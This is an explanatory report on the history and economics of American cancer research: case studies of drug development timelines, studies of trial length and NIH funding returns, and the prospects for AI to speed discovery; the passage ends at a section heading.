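Some trends are getting worse. In an editorial with the same title as the society's report, *Cancer statistics, 2026*, Lara and Hershman (2026) note that more men are being diagnosed with advanced prostate cancer and that breast cancer is becoming more common, especially in women under 50. The society also reports rising incidence of pancreatic and uterine cancer. When more people get a cancer, treatment has to improve just to keep its death rate level.

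The Moonshot had lost much of its support by 2026. Its dedicated funding ended with fiscal 2023, and Congress did not renew it. Biden, its main sponsor, left office in January 2025. The goal for 2047 therefore depends on the NCI's ordinary research and on a health system that no cancer program controls. The NCI avoided a deep budget cut for fiscal 2026.

*Cancer statistics, 2026* warns that federal cuts to research and health insurance would halt progress, according to The ASCO Post. The insurance cuts would probably affect the death rate much sooner than the research cuts. People who lose their insurance may miss a scan or a course of treatment within months, and some will die sooner as a result. Canceling a research project causes no deaths that year, and the effect might not show in the death rate until the 2040s.

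## How long a discovery takes to reach patients

Medical researchers often say that a discovery takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* collects studies showing that the number depends heavily on the starting point. One study gives a range of 10 to 17 years from a drug's discovery to its sale, but scientists usually have to learn a great deal before they can look for the drug. In four well-known cases from cancer medicine, 23 to 41 years passed between the first laboratory clue and the first approved product.

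### Imatinib, 1960 to 2001

Chronic myeloid leukemia is a cancer of the cells that make blood. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford, working in Philadelphia, found an abnormally small chromosome in patients with the disease. They had first improved the method for viewing chromosomes in dividing cells, according to the review *Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*. Their finding was the first link between a cancer and a particular chromosome defect, but nobody could see what the defect was. Most scientists thought the chromosome had simply lost a piece and did not know where it had gone, as Ishihara, Kohno and Kumatori (1974) recalled in *PH1 translocation involving chromosomes 21 and 22*.

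Janet Rowley found the piece in 1973. She used new stains that give each chromosome its own pattern of bands, and saw that chromosomes 9 and 22 had swapped ends. The next step required gene cloning, a way to isolate and copy single genes. Cloning showed that the swap joins two genes into one, which makes an enzyme that constantly signals the cell to grow, as *In Vitro Chromosome Translocations* explains. *Proof of Concept to Clinical Confirmation* dates the discovery of the joined gene to 1982 and the proof that it causes leukemia in mice to 1990.

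By then, chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy were making compounds to block enzymes of this family, and one of the compounds became imatinib. The first trial began in June 1998. Blood counts returned to normal in nearly all patients on adequate doses, usually within weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved imatinib for sale in May 2001 without waiting for evidence that patients lived longer. Patients did live longer, and in a later trial 89 percent of newly diagnosed patients who started on imatinib were alive after five years.

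### KRAS drugs, 1982 to 2026

In 1982, the year scientists traced a bladder cancer to one changed letter of DNA, researchers found an overactive gene called KRAS in human lung cancer cells. KRAS makes a protein that switches cell growth on and off, and mutations in the gene can leave the protein switched on. These mutations drive more than 90 percent of pancreatic cancers. The first drug to target KRAS was approved in 2021, 39 years after the discovery.

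Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. In Wahner (2026), *Daraxonrasib's Expanding Reach Signals a New Phase of RAS Inhibition*, the pancreatic cancer specialist Brian Wolpin describes the KRAS protein as "a bit of a round ball" with few places for a drug to stick. Its one obvious pocket is occupied by a molecule that binds very tightly and is abundant in cells. In the 1990s, companies tried to block an enzyme that attaches KRAS to the cell membrane, but a second enzyme attached it instead. Many researchers gave up and called KRAS "undruggable."

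In 2013 Kevan Shokat's laboratory in San Francisco found a hidden pocket in one mutant form of the KRAS protein, along with compounds that bond permanently to the mutated spot. Amgen's drug sotorasib uses that pocket. The first patients took it in 2018, and in May 2021 the FDA approved it for lung cancers with this mutation because it had shrunk tumors in about a third of patients. In a later trial, sotorasib held back the cancer for about a month longer than chemotherapy did, but patients did not live longer. In January 2025 the FDA also approved it, together with an antibody, for some colorectal cancers.

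Few pancreatic cancers have the mutation that sotorasib needs. Daraxonrasib, from Revolution Medicines, works against many forms of KRAS. It attaches to another protein in the cell, cyclophilin A, and the two together then bind to RAS proteins, the family that includes KRAS. In a trial of 500 people with previously treated pancreatic cancer that had spread, median survival was 13.2 months with daraxonrasib and 6.7 months with chemotherapy. The FDA (2026) approved it on August 26, 2026, six and a half months ahead of its own deadline. "This medicine is not a cure," the oncologist Andrew Coveler said in KPBS's *FDA approves landmark pancreatic cancer drug that's shown to improve survival* (2026). Tumors become resistant to it, often by reactivating the signals it blocks. A month's supply costs about $39,800.

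### Ipilimumab, 1987 to 2011

In 1987 French scientists discovered a gene in the immune system's T cells and named its product CTLA-4. They did not know what it did, and for several years some researchers believed that it helped T cells attack. By 1995 experiments had shown that it restrains them. Mice bred without CTLA-4 died within weeks as their T cells multiplied out of control. In 1996 James Allison's laboratory at Berkeley reported that blocking CTLA-4 with an antibody had enabled mice to destroy their tumors.

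Making an antibody for patients depended on two inventions. Since 1975 scientists had known how to make unlimited amounts of a single antibody, called a monoclonal antibody. But these came from mouse cells, and patients' immune systems often attacked them. In 1994 two groups reported mice that carried human antibody genes, which solved that problem. Several companies then turned Allison down before one agreed to develop the drug. The first patients received the drug, ipilimumab, in 2000.

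Ipilimumab took another eleven years to reach the market. Some tumors grew before they shrank, so doctors could conclude too early that the drug had failed. The main trial enrolled 676 people with advanced melanoma between 2004 and 2008, and its organizers eventually changed the main measure from tumor shrinkage to survival. Patients who got ipilimumab lived for a median of 10 months, against 6.4 months for those who got only an experimental vaccine. About a fifth of patients lived for three years or more, and many of those for much longer, which was the drug's main benefit but isn't reflected in the medians. The FDA approved the drug in March 2011.

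### The papillomavirus vaccine, 1983 to 2006

Papillomavirus does not grow in ordinary cell cultures, so virologists could not study it as they had studied polio. Harald zur Hausen's group in Germany instead cloned the virus's DNA and searched tumors for matching DNA. In 1983 the group reported finding a new type, HPV 16, in many cervical cancers. Together with HPV 18, which they found soon afterward, it causes about 70 percent of these cancers.

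A vaccine made from the whole human papillomavirus (HPV) would have carried the virus's cancer-causing genes. In 1991 Jian Zhou and Ian Frazer in Australia got the proteins of the virus's outer coat to assemble into empty shells, which look like the virus to the immune system but contain none of its DNA. A group at the NCI soon found a version that produced a much stronger immune response. Trials in people began in the late 1990s, and the FDA approved the first vaccine in June 2006.

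The trials counted infections and precancerous growths, because cancers would have taken decades to appear. Direct evidence that the vaccine prevents cancer came in 2020, when Jiayao Lei and colleagues published a study of nearly 1.7 million Swedish girls and women. Those vaccinated before the age of 17 had 88 percent less cervical cancer than the unvaccinated. An English study found an 87 percent reduction among girls offered the vaccine at 12 or 13. Most of the effect on deaths is still to come, because a girl vaccinated at 12 in 2008 is 30 in 2026, and most women who die of cervical cancer are much older.

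| | First clue | First human trials | First approval | Years before trials | Years in trials and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imatinib | 1960 | 1998 | 2001 | 38 | 3 |
| Sotorasib | 1982 | 2018 | 2021 | 36 | 3 |
| Ipilimumab | 1987 | 2000 | 2011 | 13 | 11 |
| HPV vaccine | 1983 | about 1998 | 2006 | 15 | 8 |
| Daraxonrasib | 1982 | 2022 | 2026 | 40 | 4 |

### Which delays money could have shortened

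For the first four products in the table, 102 of the combined 127 years passed before anyone tested the product on a person. Trials probably make up a larger share of the wait for most drugs, since these four are famous successes and three of them won approval on early signs of benefit instead of survival.

Part of the delay before trials came from a lack of knowledge. For eight years after 1987, even a company with unlimited money could not have known whether to block CTLA-4 or stimulate it. More laboratories might have answered the question sooner, but only if their leaders had thought an obscure T-cell protein was worth studying, and before 1995 they had no particular reason to see it as a cancer target.

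In other years scientists lacked tools. Nowell and Hungerford needed better stains to identify the swapped pieces, and isolating the joined gene required cloning. DNA sequencing lets doctors find the roughly one in eight lung cancer patients who have the mutation that sotorasib targets, and X-ray images of the protein with a compound attached showed chemists the hidden pocket. Cloning grew out of work on bacteria, and monoclonal antibodies out of basic immunology. A larger cancer budget speeds up such inventions only if it also funds research with no obvious connection to cancer.

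Money could have helped more where the means existed but few people used them. Shokat's laboratory found the KRAS pocket with a screening method that other chemists had published in 2000. Someone could perhaps have found it years earlier, but the failures of the 1990s had discouraged the field, and the NCI didn't start its own large RAS program until 2013. Allison's search for a company is a clearer example, although it added only a few years.

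More money can speed up recruitment for clinical trials by paying for more hospitals, but it does less to shorten the wait for patients to relapse or die. Recruitment was the longer part of the main ipilimumab trial, which took four years to enroll patients who typically lived for less than a year. *Trial Sponsorship and Time to Reporting* found that company-funded trials report results sooner than trials run by cooperative groups, which are networks of hospitals that do research together. This was true whether or not a trial used an outcome that can be measured sooner than survival. The two groups of trials differ in other ways too, but some of the gap is probably administrative delay that a better-funded group could avoid.

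The last delay is *adoption*. In 2013 the Japanese government stopped recommending the HPV vaccine after reports of side effects that later studies did not confirm. Uptake fell from about 70 percent of eligible girls to less than 1 percent. The government did not resume its recommendation for more than eight years, a kind of delay that laboratory funding does not shorten.

### How trial length steers research

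The length of a trial also affects which drugs companies develop. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One tested a drug in men whose cancer had spread. It followed them for a median of about 13 months and took three years in all. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. It followed the men for a median of nine years and took 18 years in all. A company funded the short trial, and the NCI funded the long one.

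Patents give companies a reason to prefer short trials, and impatient investors strengthen that preference. An American patent lasts 20 years, and companies almost always file before trials begin. A three-year trial that starts right after filing leaves 17 years of protected sales, while an 18-year trial leaves two. In Budish and colleagues' model, the patent covers a share of the drug's useful life equal to 1 − δ^(P − T), where P is the length of the patent, T is the time the drug takes to reach the market and δ is the value of next year's use relative to this year's. With δ at 0.95, that share is 58 percent after a three-year trial and 10 percent after an 18-year trial.

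To test this, they matched trials from an NCI registry covering 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. They used survival as a proxy for trial length because trials have to run longer when patients live longer. The registry had nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant organs, where five-year survival is about 10 percent, and about 6,000 for localized cancers, where it is about 70 percent. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials, and the difference grew when they adjusted for the number of patients.

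That pattern could also arise if early cancers offer fewer promising ideas or their patients have less need of new drugs. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukemias and lymphomas, where the FDA accepts *surrogate endpoints*, measures such as blood counts that stand in for survival and can be observed sooner. Companies had used them for 92 percent of approved drugs against blood cancers and 53 percent of those against other cancers. Blood cancers with better survival did not have fewer trials. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers attracted about as many trials as the others. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials even among the deadliest cancers.

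This is clever evidence, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Drugs worked against blood cancers earlier than against most solid tumors, and scientists may have had particularly good ideas for treating the less deadly cancers.

Comparing public and private funding supports their view more directly. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Almost every trial longer than 20 years with a known sponsor had public funding. However, about half of all trials did not list a sponsor. Budish and colleagues also found that each of the six products the FDA had approved to prevent cancer had relied either on a surrogate endpoint, as the HPV vaccine did, or on trials paid for mainly with public money.

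They then estimated how many years of life were lost because trials take so long. If survival for other cancers had improved as it did for blood cancers between 1973 and 2003, five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about one extra year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, the loss is 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate attributes the whole difference between blood cancers and other cancers to the length of trials. Private companies aren't responsible for all of the loss, since a government would also prefer to have results sooner.

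*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of trials in the least developed countries, claims to contradict these findings. It found that companies there mostly sponsored research on breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and survival is good for three of the four. But these are also among the most common cancers, and Budish and colleagues adjusted for how common each cancer is.

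Surrogate endpoints raise a more serious problem. They have spread far beyond blood cancers, and according to *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers*, only a third of recent trials in those diseases used survival as their main measure. Many used the time until the tumor grows, which often fails to predict how long patients live. Sotorasib, for example, shrank tumors without extending lives. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* also gives reasons to doubt that surrogates save as much time as they seem to. Validating a surrogate takes many trials, and companies may then use it to test drugs on healthier patients, who offer a larger market but take longer to study.

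### Whether AI can shorten the wait

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argued that a few gifted scientists make a large share of the important discoveries, and that many could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defense system, for about 25 years before they turned it into a tool for editing genes. The hidden pocket in KRAS is another example, if chemists could have found it a decade sooner.

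Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a looser prediction in 2025: "maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." This has the same form as the forecast Senator Yarborough remembered, with gigawatts in place of a billion dollars a year. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that the world's AI data centers already use an estimated 30 gigawatts. Altman presumably meant much better models working only on cancer, so the comparison does not refute him, but it does show that such a number means little without an estimate of the work required.

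The main objection is that experiments can go no faster than the living things they study. Cells take time to divide and mice take time to breed, as Transformer points out, and biologists often have to kill a cell to measure what is inside it. AI has done best where the data already existed. DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict protein shapes using a large public collection of shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring. No comparable collection exists for how tumors evolve in patients. Faster laboratory tests would not necessarily help. Mirzayans and Murray (2022), in *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?*, warn that common drug tests last only days, while tumor cells that seem to have stopped growing for good can start again weeks or months later. The review is one-sided, but this mismatch in timing is easy to see.

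The four cases give a rough idea of how much the trials matter. If AI had made everything before the first human trial ten times faster and changed nothing else, the 127 years would have shrunk to about 35, a 3.6-fold speedup. Even if the earlier work had taken no time, the speedup would have been only about fivefold. Amodei's tenfold compression would therefore require faster trials too, at least for a single chain of discoveries. It is easier to achieve across a whole field, because companies can test hundreds of drugs at once. After an initial wait, new drugs could arrive ten times as often without faster trials, except where one drug depends on what doctors learned from the last.

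Amodei expects trials to get shorter because AI will find drugs that work better. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, replies that a drug's better odds of working don't make it faster to prove that it works. Both are partly right. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 840 deaths to reliably detect the benefit of a drug that lowers the risk of dying by 20 percent, but only about 50 if the drug lowers it by 60 percent, as daraxonrasib did. Fifty deaths occur within months among people with advanced pancreatic cancer but may take years among people with early cancers, although a larger trial would reach that number sooner. A bigger effect does not shorten a trial when the benefit comes late. For example, no trial could have shown by 2010 that vaccinating 12-year-olds in 2008 prevents cancer in middle age.

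So far AI has done little for cancer patients. Investors and companies put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024, according to Transformer, yet no drug described as an AI discovery has reached the market. In 2021 Exscientia, a British company, began testing a cancer drug that its software had helped to design in about eight months. It stopped the trial in 2023 because it doubted that a safe dose would be strong enough. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of AI-discovered drugs for all diseases. Between 80 and 90 percent had passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. About 40 percent had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that is close to the usual rate. Only ten drugs had reached the second phase, but the results are what one would expect if AI has improved the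 design of molecules but not yet the choice of which protein to target.

Some claims of success have also turned out to be wrong. In *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, Piper (2026) describes a widely shared paper which reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials. The paper turned out to be a fraud. People have also credited AI with a Moderna cancer vaccine that, according to Transformer, was in human trials before ChatGPT came out. Amodei conceded in 2026 that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world."

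He now wants regulators to prepare for a surge in effective drugs and to approve the best ones faster. Teslo would rather see more early trials in people, started sooner. Both want better surrogate endpoints, and AI could help find them by searching patient records for measurements that predict survival. A reliable surrogate for early breast cancer might shorten every later trial by years. But researchers would first have to validate it by following thousands of women until enough of them had relapsed or died.

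## What the extra research money bought

Nobody knows when today's cancer treatments would have arrived if Congress had left the NCI's budget at its 1971 level. The forecast of a cure by 1976 was wrong, but the extra money may still have brought treatments sooner. Without that money, imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001, might not have arrived until 2011, or it might have arrived just as soon.

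Comparing the years before and after 1971 can't show what the extra money bought, because smoking, screening and older discoveries were also changing the death rate. The right comparison is with a world without the funding increase, where the NCI would still have had $233 million a year and charities, companies and other governments might have spent more to fill the gap. The available evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns the decades after the surge.

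### Years of life saved per clinical trial

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, examines whether a given amount of research produces less progress than it used to, using cancer as one of its cases. It measures progress by how much life expectancy rises when cancer becomes less deadly. This is the share of deaths that cancer causes, multiplied by the years of life lost in a typical cancer death and the percentage fall in cancer mortality. In round numbers, if cancer causes a quarter of deaths, each takes 20 years of life and mortality falls by 2 percent, the gain is 0.25 × 20 × 0.02, or 0.1 years per person. That is 100 years of life per 1,000 people, which is about the peak the paper found around 1990. By the 2000s the gain had fallen to around 60.

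"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculated mortality from the five-year survival of patients aged 50 and over. It measured research effort first by the number of papers on cancer in PubMed, a database of medical literature, and then by the number of those papers that reported clinical trials.

| 1975 to 2006 | Number of papers rose by a factor of | Years of life saved per paper fell by a factor of |
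|---|---|---|
| All cancers, all papers | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| All cancers, clinical trials only | 14.1 | 4.8 |
| Breast cancer, all papers | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials only | 16.3 | 22.6 |

The result in the first row is better than the paper's title suggests. It implies that the gain in life expectancy nearly tripled while the number of papers rose 3.5-fold. Years of life saved per trial also rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, and only then fell, from more than 8 per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over 1 in 2006. If the 1970s surge had mostly paid for poor research, results in the years right after it would probably have been worse. However, patients in those years were also benefiting from drugs that predated the surge.

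The measure counts only people diagnosed with cancer, so someone who quits smoking and never gets lung cancer adds nothing to it. That helps in judging treatment, but it leaves out the benefits of prevention research. Less smoking still raises average survival, even if no treatment improves, because fewer people get lung cancer, which is especially deadly.

Earlier diagnosis raises survival too. Bailar and Gornik point out that reported prostate cancer incidence doubled between 1974 and 1990, from 65.6 to 131.8 per 100,000, as a new blood test came into use. Deaths did not visibly change. So part of the peak around 1990 may be an illusion, and if it is, so is part of the later decline.

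The long delay between research and its benefits is also a problem, but probably a smaller one than it seems. If the number of trials grows at a steady rate, comparing each year's gains with the trials of ten years earlier raises the gains per trial by the same proportion every year, so the downward trend remains. A bigger problem is that the data end in 2006, before the first of the new immunotherapies reached the market.

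Even a perfect version of this measure would be an average, so it would not show what the *extra* research achieved. A crash program can lower the average by putting too many people on the same problems at once, but the average can also fall because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries, which is not the program's fault.

### Grants that just made the cut

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) came closer to measuring cause and effect by making use of how the NIH awards grants. Committees of scientists score the applications in their field, and each institute funds its applications in order of rank until the money runs out. Applications just above the cutoff are about as good as those just below it, so chance largely decides which of them get funded.

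Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff. Suppose ten of these concern signals inside cancer cells. On average, five should be funded. If seven are, that area receives two grants' worth of unexpected money. The researchers compared areas that got more of this unexpected money with areas that got less, and counted the patents companies later obtained on related work.

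An extra $10 million, in 2010 dollars, led to 2.7 more patents, or about one for every two to three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 5.3. A simpler comparison that doesn't rely on windfalls gives a more precise estimate of 3.6 patents, but it is more prone to bias because money may flow to areas that were about to succeed anyway. The count includes patents that cite no NIH research, so it would not have risen if public money had merely replaced research that companies would have done themselves.

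At average funding levels, 1 percent more money led to roughly 0.4 percent more patents. This rough measure suggests that the returns to effort were well above zero but well below proportional.

The benefits also spread to other diseases. When Azoulay and colleagues estimated the effects separately, $10 million led to 1.4 more patents in the disease area that received the money and 2.2 more in other areas. The search for tumor viruses, for example, helped researchers when AIDS appeared. Judging the NCI's research by cancer deaths alone therefore undervalues it. But cancer patients also benefit from research at other institutes, whose budgets barely grew while the NCI's grew rapidly.

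Few patents lead to drugs, and Azoulay and colleagues found that it took about $130 million to produce one more patent on a drug that had reached late-stage trials or the market. Up to 1980, the NCI received around $2.3 billion more than it would have if its budget had stayed at the 1971 level, which is about $12.6 billion in 2010 dollars. At the rates they found, this would have bought some 3,400 patents, about 100 of them on such drugs.

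That calculation gives only a sense of scale. The study covers grants from 1980 to 2005 across the whole NIH and has no separate estimate for cancer. Part of the surge also went to contracts and cancer control, which the study did not examine. A doubled budget also has to fund applications much further down the list than a small windfall does. Near the cutoff, an application's rank did not predict how many papers or patents it would produce, but across all funded grants better scores do go with better results, so the quality of the research probably falls as an expansion grows.

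### If the NIH had been smaller

Recent proposals to cut the NIH's budget have prompted economists to study what would have happened if the agency had spent less in the past. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* summarizes a 2025 paper that he wrote with three of the economists behind the patent study. They identified the lowest-ranked 40 percent of grants awarded between 1980 and 2007, which a smaller NIH would not have funded, and looked for links between those grants and later drugs.

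Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* reports that, of 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023, 40 had a patent that directly acknowledged NIH money, and 14 had one that acknowledged one of the low-ranked grants. But 286 were linked to papers that the low-ranked grants had funded. Imatinib was among the drugs that depended on research a smaller NIH would have dropped, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut*.

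Fourteen out of 40 is 35 percent, close to what one would expect if low-ranked grants were about as useful as the rest. The numbers are small, and one drug can be linked to several grants, but this is evidence against the idea that marginal funding buys nothing. It doesn't show that the drugs would never have existed without these grants, because inventors sometimes cite papers they didn't need, and another funder might have paid for the same work.

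A real cut in research funding would have been a better test, but the big one proposed for 2026 never happened, according to Fierce Biotech's *AACR* (2026). In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office found that the cuts then under discussion could reduce the number of new drugs over three decades, as The ASCO Post's *CBO Report Finds Federal Cuts to NIH Would Threaten New Drug Development* reports.

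Estimates for the NCI's own clinical trials look far more impressive. The Cancer Letter reported in 2021 that trials run by the institute's national network had given American patients up to 14 million years of life since 1980. ACS CAN (2025), the lobbying arm of the American Cancer Society, puts the cost at $326 per year of life. Together these figures imply a total of about $4.6 billion, less than the NCI now receives in a year. The $326 figure must therefore exclude most of the research that made the treatments possible. Crediting the program with the whole gain also assumes that nobody else would have tested those treatments.

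*Association of National Cancer Institute–Sponsored Clinical Trial Network Group Studies* (Unger, Nghiem and colleagues, 2019) linked 82 of 182 large NCI trials to treatment guidelines or new uses for drugs. The federal cost was $16.6 million per influential trial. Some of the 82 had negative results, which can steer doctors away from treatments that don't work.

### Children, testicular cancer and the pancreas

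If money drives progress, outcomes should improve faster for cancers that attract more research. Lichtenberg's *The impact of biomedical innovation on cancer mortality* describes a test of this that compares types of cancer while allowing for changes in how many people get each one. Bloom and colleagues cite another of his studies, covering 1999 to 2013, which found that more publications on a cancer were followed by better outcomes for its patients. But scientists also write more about cancers where they are making progress, so the causation may partly run the other way.

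Childhood cancer is the strongest case for the program, because neither smoking nor screening can explain why its death rates halved after the 1970s. Bailar and Gornik found that the rates fell slightly faster in the last ten years of their data than in the previous ten.

However, this success began well before 1971. Farber's first leukemia drugs date from the 1940s, and by the early 1970s many children with leukemia were already living for years. Much of the later progress came from trials that refined the doses and combinations of existing drugs. Companies had little reason to pay for such trials, since childhood cancer is rare. Without the surge, children's death rates would probably have kept falling, but more slowly.

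Leukemia also suited the methods of the time. Doctors could take a blood sample and see within weeks whether a drug was working, then adjust the next treatment. With a tumor deep in the body, they had to wait much longer to find out.

Testicular cancer became curable largely because of a lucky accident. In the 1960s Barnett Rosenberg, a biophysicist in Michigan, was passing an electric current through bacteria when they stopped dividing. Platinum compounds from his electrodes were the cause, and one of them became the drug cisplatin. In 1974 Lawrence Einhorn in Indiana began combining it with two older drugs, and most of his patients with advanced testicular cancer went into complete remission. Public money helped pay for testing cisplatin, but Rosenberg made the crucial observation before the Act, and not as part of a plan to cure cancer. Cisplatin later helped some people with advanced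 lung cancer live longer but rarely cured them.

Pancreatic cancer has been harder to treat because it usually spreads before it causes symptoms and, until daraxonrasib, no drug could block the KRAS mutations behind most cases.

Funding doesn't explain these differences well. The table uses figures from *A comparison of cancer burden and research spending reveals discrepancies*, including estimated deaths for 2010. The last column shows NCI funding per death.

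| Cancer | Deaths a year | NCI funding ($ million) | Funding per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervix | 4,210 | 76.5 | $18,200 |
| Breast | 40,230 | 631.2 | $15,700 |
| Brain and nervous system | 13,140 | 193.1 | $14,700 |
| Colon and rectum | 51,370 | 270.4 | $5,300 |
| Bladder | 14,680 | 22.6 | $1,500 |

Brain cancer received almost as much research money per death as breast cancer and nearly three times as much as colorectal cancer. Yet Bailar and Gornik found that the brain cancer death rate rose slightly between 1979 and 1993, while the colorectal cancer death rate fell substantially, perhaps because of earlier detection. The funding figures date from decades after the 1970s, so they don't show what each cancer received then.

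Recent figures for pancreatic cancer suggest the same. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted a summary of an NIH-supported study, lists $440 million in NIH funding and about 49,000 deaths. That is five times as much funding per death as for the most common kind of lung cancer. The comparison is rough at best, because the summary gives an implausibly low number of prostate cancer deaths.

The differences between cancers therefore seem to come mostly from how easy each one was to treat with the tools available. Money probably mattered more for how fast doctors could use a promising approach once they had one. But research can also make a cancer easier to treat. The KRAS protein seemed impossible to target until chemists found a pocket where a drug could bind, and that search needed funding.

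### Countries that spent less

In the early years, there was little sign that the United States had pulled ahead of countries that spent less on cancer research. Its record looks unremarkable beside the World Health Organization's figures for other developed countries up to 1980, and the sharp fall in deaths among the young that Doll described also occurred in other countries.

Comparing countries can reveal only the benefits that stay in the United States, such as better hospitals and easier access to trials, because other countries can use American discoveries. If the surge brought a drug forward by five years, patients in Britain and Sweden also got it about five years sooner. There would then be no gap between the countries, even though the program had worked. Any gap that does appear may have more to do with smoking, screening or health insurance.

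Americans benefit from foreign research too. Imatinib came from a Swiss company, and the HPV vaccine grew out of work in Germany and Australia. This makes it hard to credit American funding even for gains in the United States. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* describes two American estimates of what medical progress achieved, regardless of who paid for it. One attributed 50 to 60 percent of the rise in cancer survival to drugs approved after 1971. The other put the benefit of better survival between 1988 and 2000 at 23 million years of life.

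### Research or higher salaries

Scientists take years to train, so if funding doubles before their numbers have grown, laboratories may compete for the same people and pay them more without getting more research done. Marston had warned in 1970 about a shortage of trained staff.

No one seems to have directly estimated how much of the surge went to higher pay. The broad price data show no sign of a large effect, since university research costs rose no faster than consumer prices during the surge. But the index of those costs covers every field, so a jump in cancer specialists' salaries might not show up in it.

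Money can also go to researchers who change little besides the name of their project. A biologist who studies cell division can apply to the NCI instead of another institute and describe the same experiments as cancer research. Many scientists had a reason to do this, because the NCI's budget was growing fast while most other institutes' budgets were flat. If they did, the amount of work officially counted as cancer research would have grown faster than the actual effort against cancer.

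Who gets the money also matters. Weber (2020) argues in *Cancer research* that output per dollar tends to fall as budgets grow. He complains that about two thirds of the NCI's standard research grants go to its designated cancer centers, leaving little for scientists elsewhere. In 2017 the NIH planned to limit how much any one scientist could receive, but dropped the idea. Weber's essay is an opinion piece with no measurements of its own, but outside virologists made a similar complaint about the Virus Cancer Program.

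The number of new projects can fall without a budget cut. In fiscal 2025 the NIH paid for more grants in full at the start instead of year by year. According to ACS CAN's *Increase FY27 Research Funding* (2026), this reduced the number of new grants at the NIH and the NCI by about 19 percent. Anthony Letai, the NCI's director, told researchers in 2026 that the number would recover once the practice had stabilized, Fierce Biotech reports. He expected the institute to fund about 11 percent of applications. If rank near the cutoff still predicts as little as it did in the patent study, the applications just below the cutoff would be about as good as those just above it.

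## Immature science or a harder problem

People usually give four reasons why no cure had arrived by 1976. Some say scientists did not yet know enough biology for a crash program to work. Others say cancer was a harder problem than the advocates believed, or that the money went to the wrong research. Optimists say the goal was sound and only the date was wrong. Most people combine these explanations, and the evidence does not single out one of them. But simple arithmetic rules out the popular story that the cure was close in 1971 and the government wasted the money.

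### A moon landing without Newton

Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, gave the best-known version of the argument that the science was immature. He compared the campaign to "trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity" (quoted in Bunk's *Richard Nixon's War On Cancer Has Lessons For Biden's New Push*). In the Memorial Sloan Kettering article, Craig Thompson objects to the moonshot comparison for much the same reason, that NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned the Apollo missions. In *Moonshot science*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) argue more generally that such projects can succeed once earlier generations have funded the basic research, often without knowing where it would lead.

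Spiegelman was working on the most exciting lead of the day. Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* (1971) reported that he had tested about 120 leukemia patients for reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that Temin and Baltimore had just discovered, and had found the most activity in the sickest. Temin told the magazine that it would take "fantastic luck" for a useful therapy to come immediately. The lead soon weakened. Mary Lasker said in an interview around 1976 that a supposed human leukemia virus now looked like contamination with a monkey virus (Columbia University Oral History Research Office, 2006).

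The dates of later discoveries support Spiegelman. When Nixon signed the Act in 1971, scientists could not yet explain the small chromosome that eventually led to imatinib, and they had not found KRAS, CTLA-4 or the papillomavirus behind most cervical cancers. A plan written then could not have listed these as targets, whatever its budget.

If the argument were true of every cancer, though, we would expect nobody to have cured one before understanding it. Sidney Farber raised this objection before Congress in 1971, saying "We cannot wait for full understanding," according to *Why We're Losing The War On Cancer (And How to Win it)* (Leaf, 2004). He cited vaccination, digitalis and aspirin, which doctors had used long before anyone knew how they worked.

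Some cancers also became treatable before doctors understood them well. William Gray, a Newsweek correspondent, was close to death from Hodgkin's disease in 1967. Doctors at the NCI gave him four drugs together, and in 1971 he wrote that he had been free of the disease for almost three years. Childhood leukemia and testicular cancer became curable while doctors knew very little about the genes involved. Cures were therefore possible without that knowledge, but without it nobody could predict which cancers trial and error would cure, and it did not cure most of the common ones.

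### Two hundred diseases

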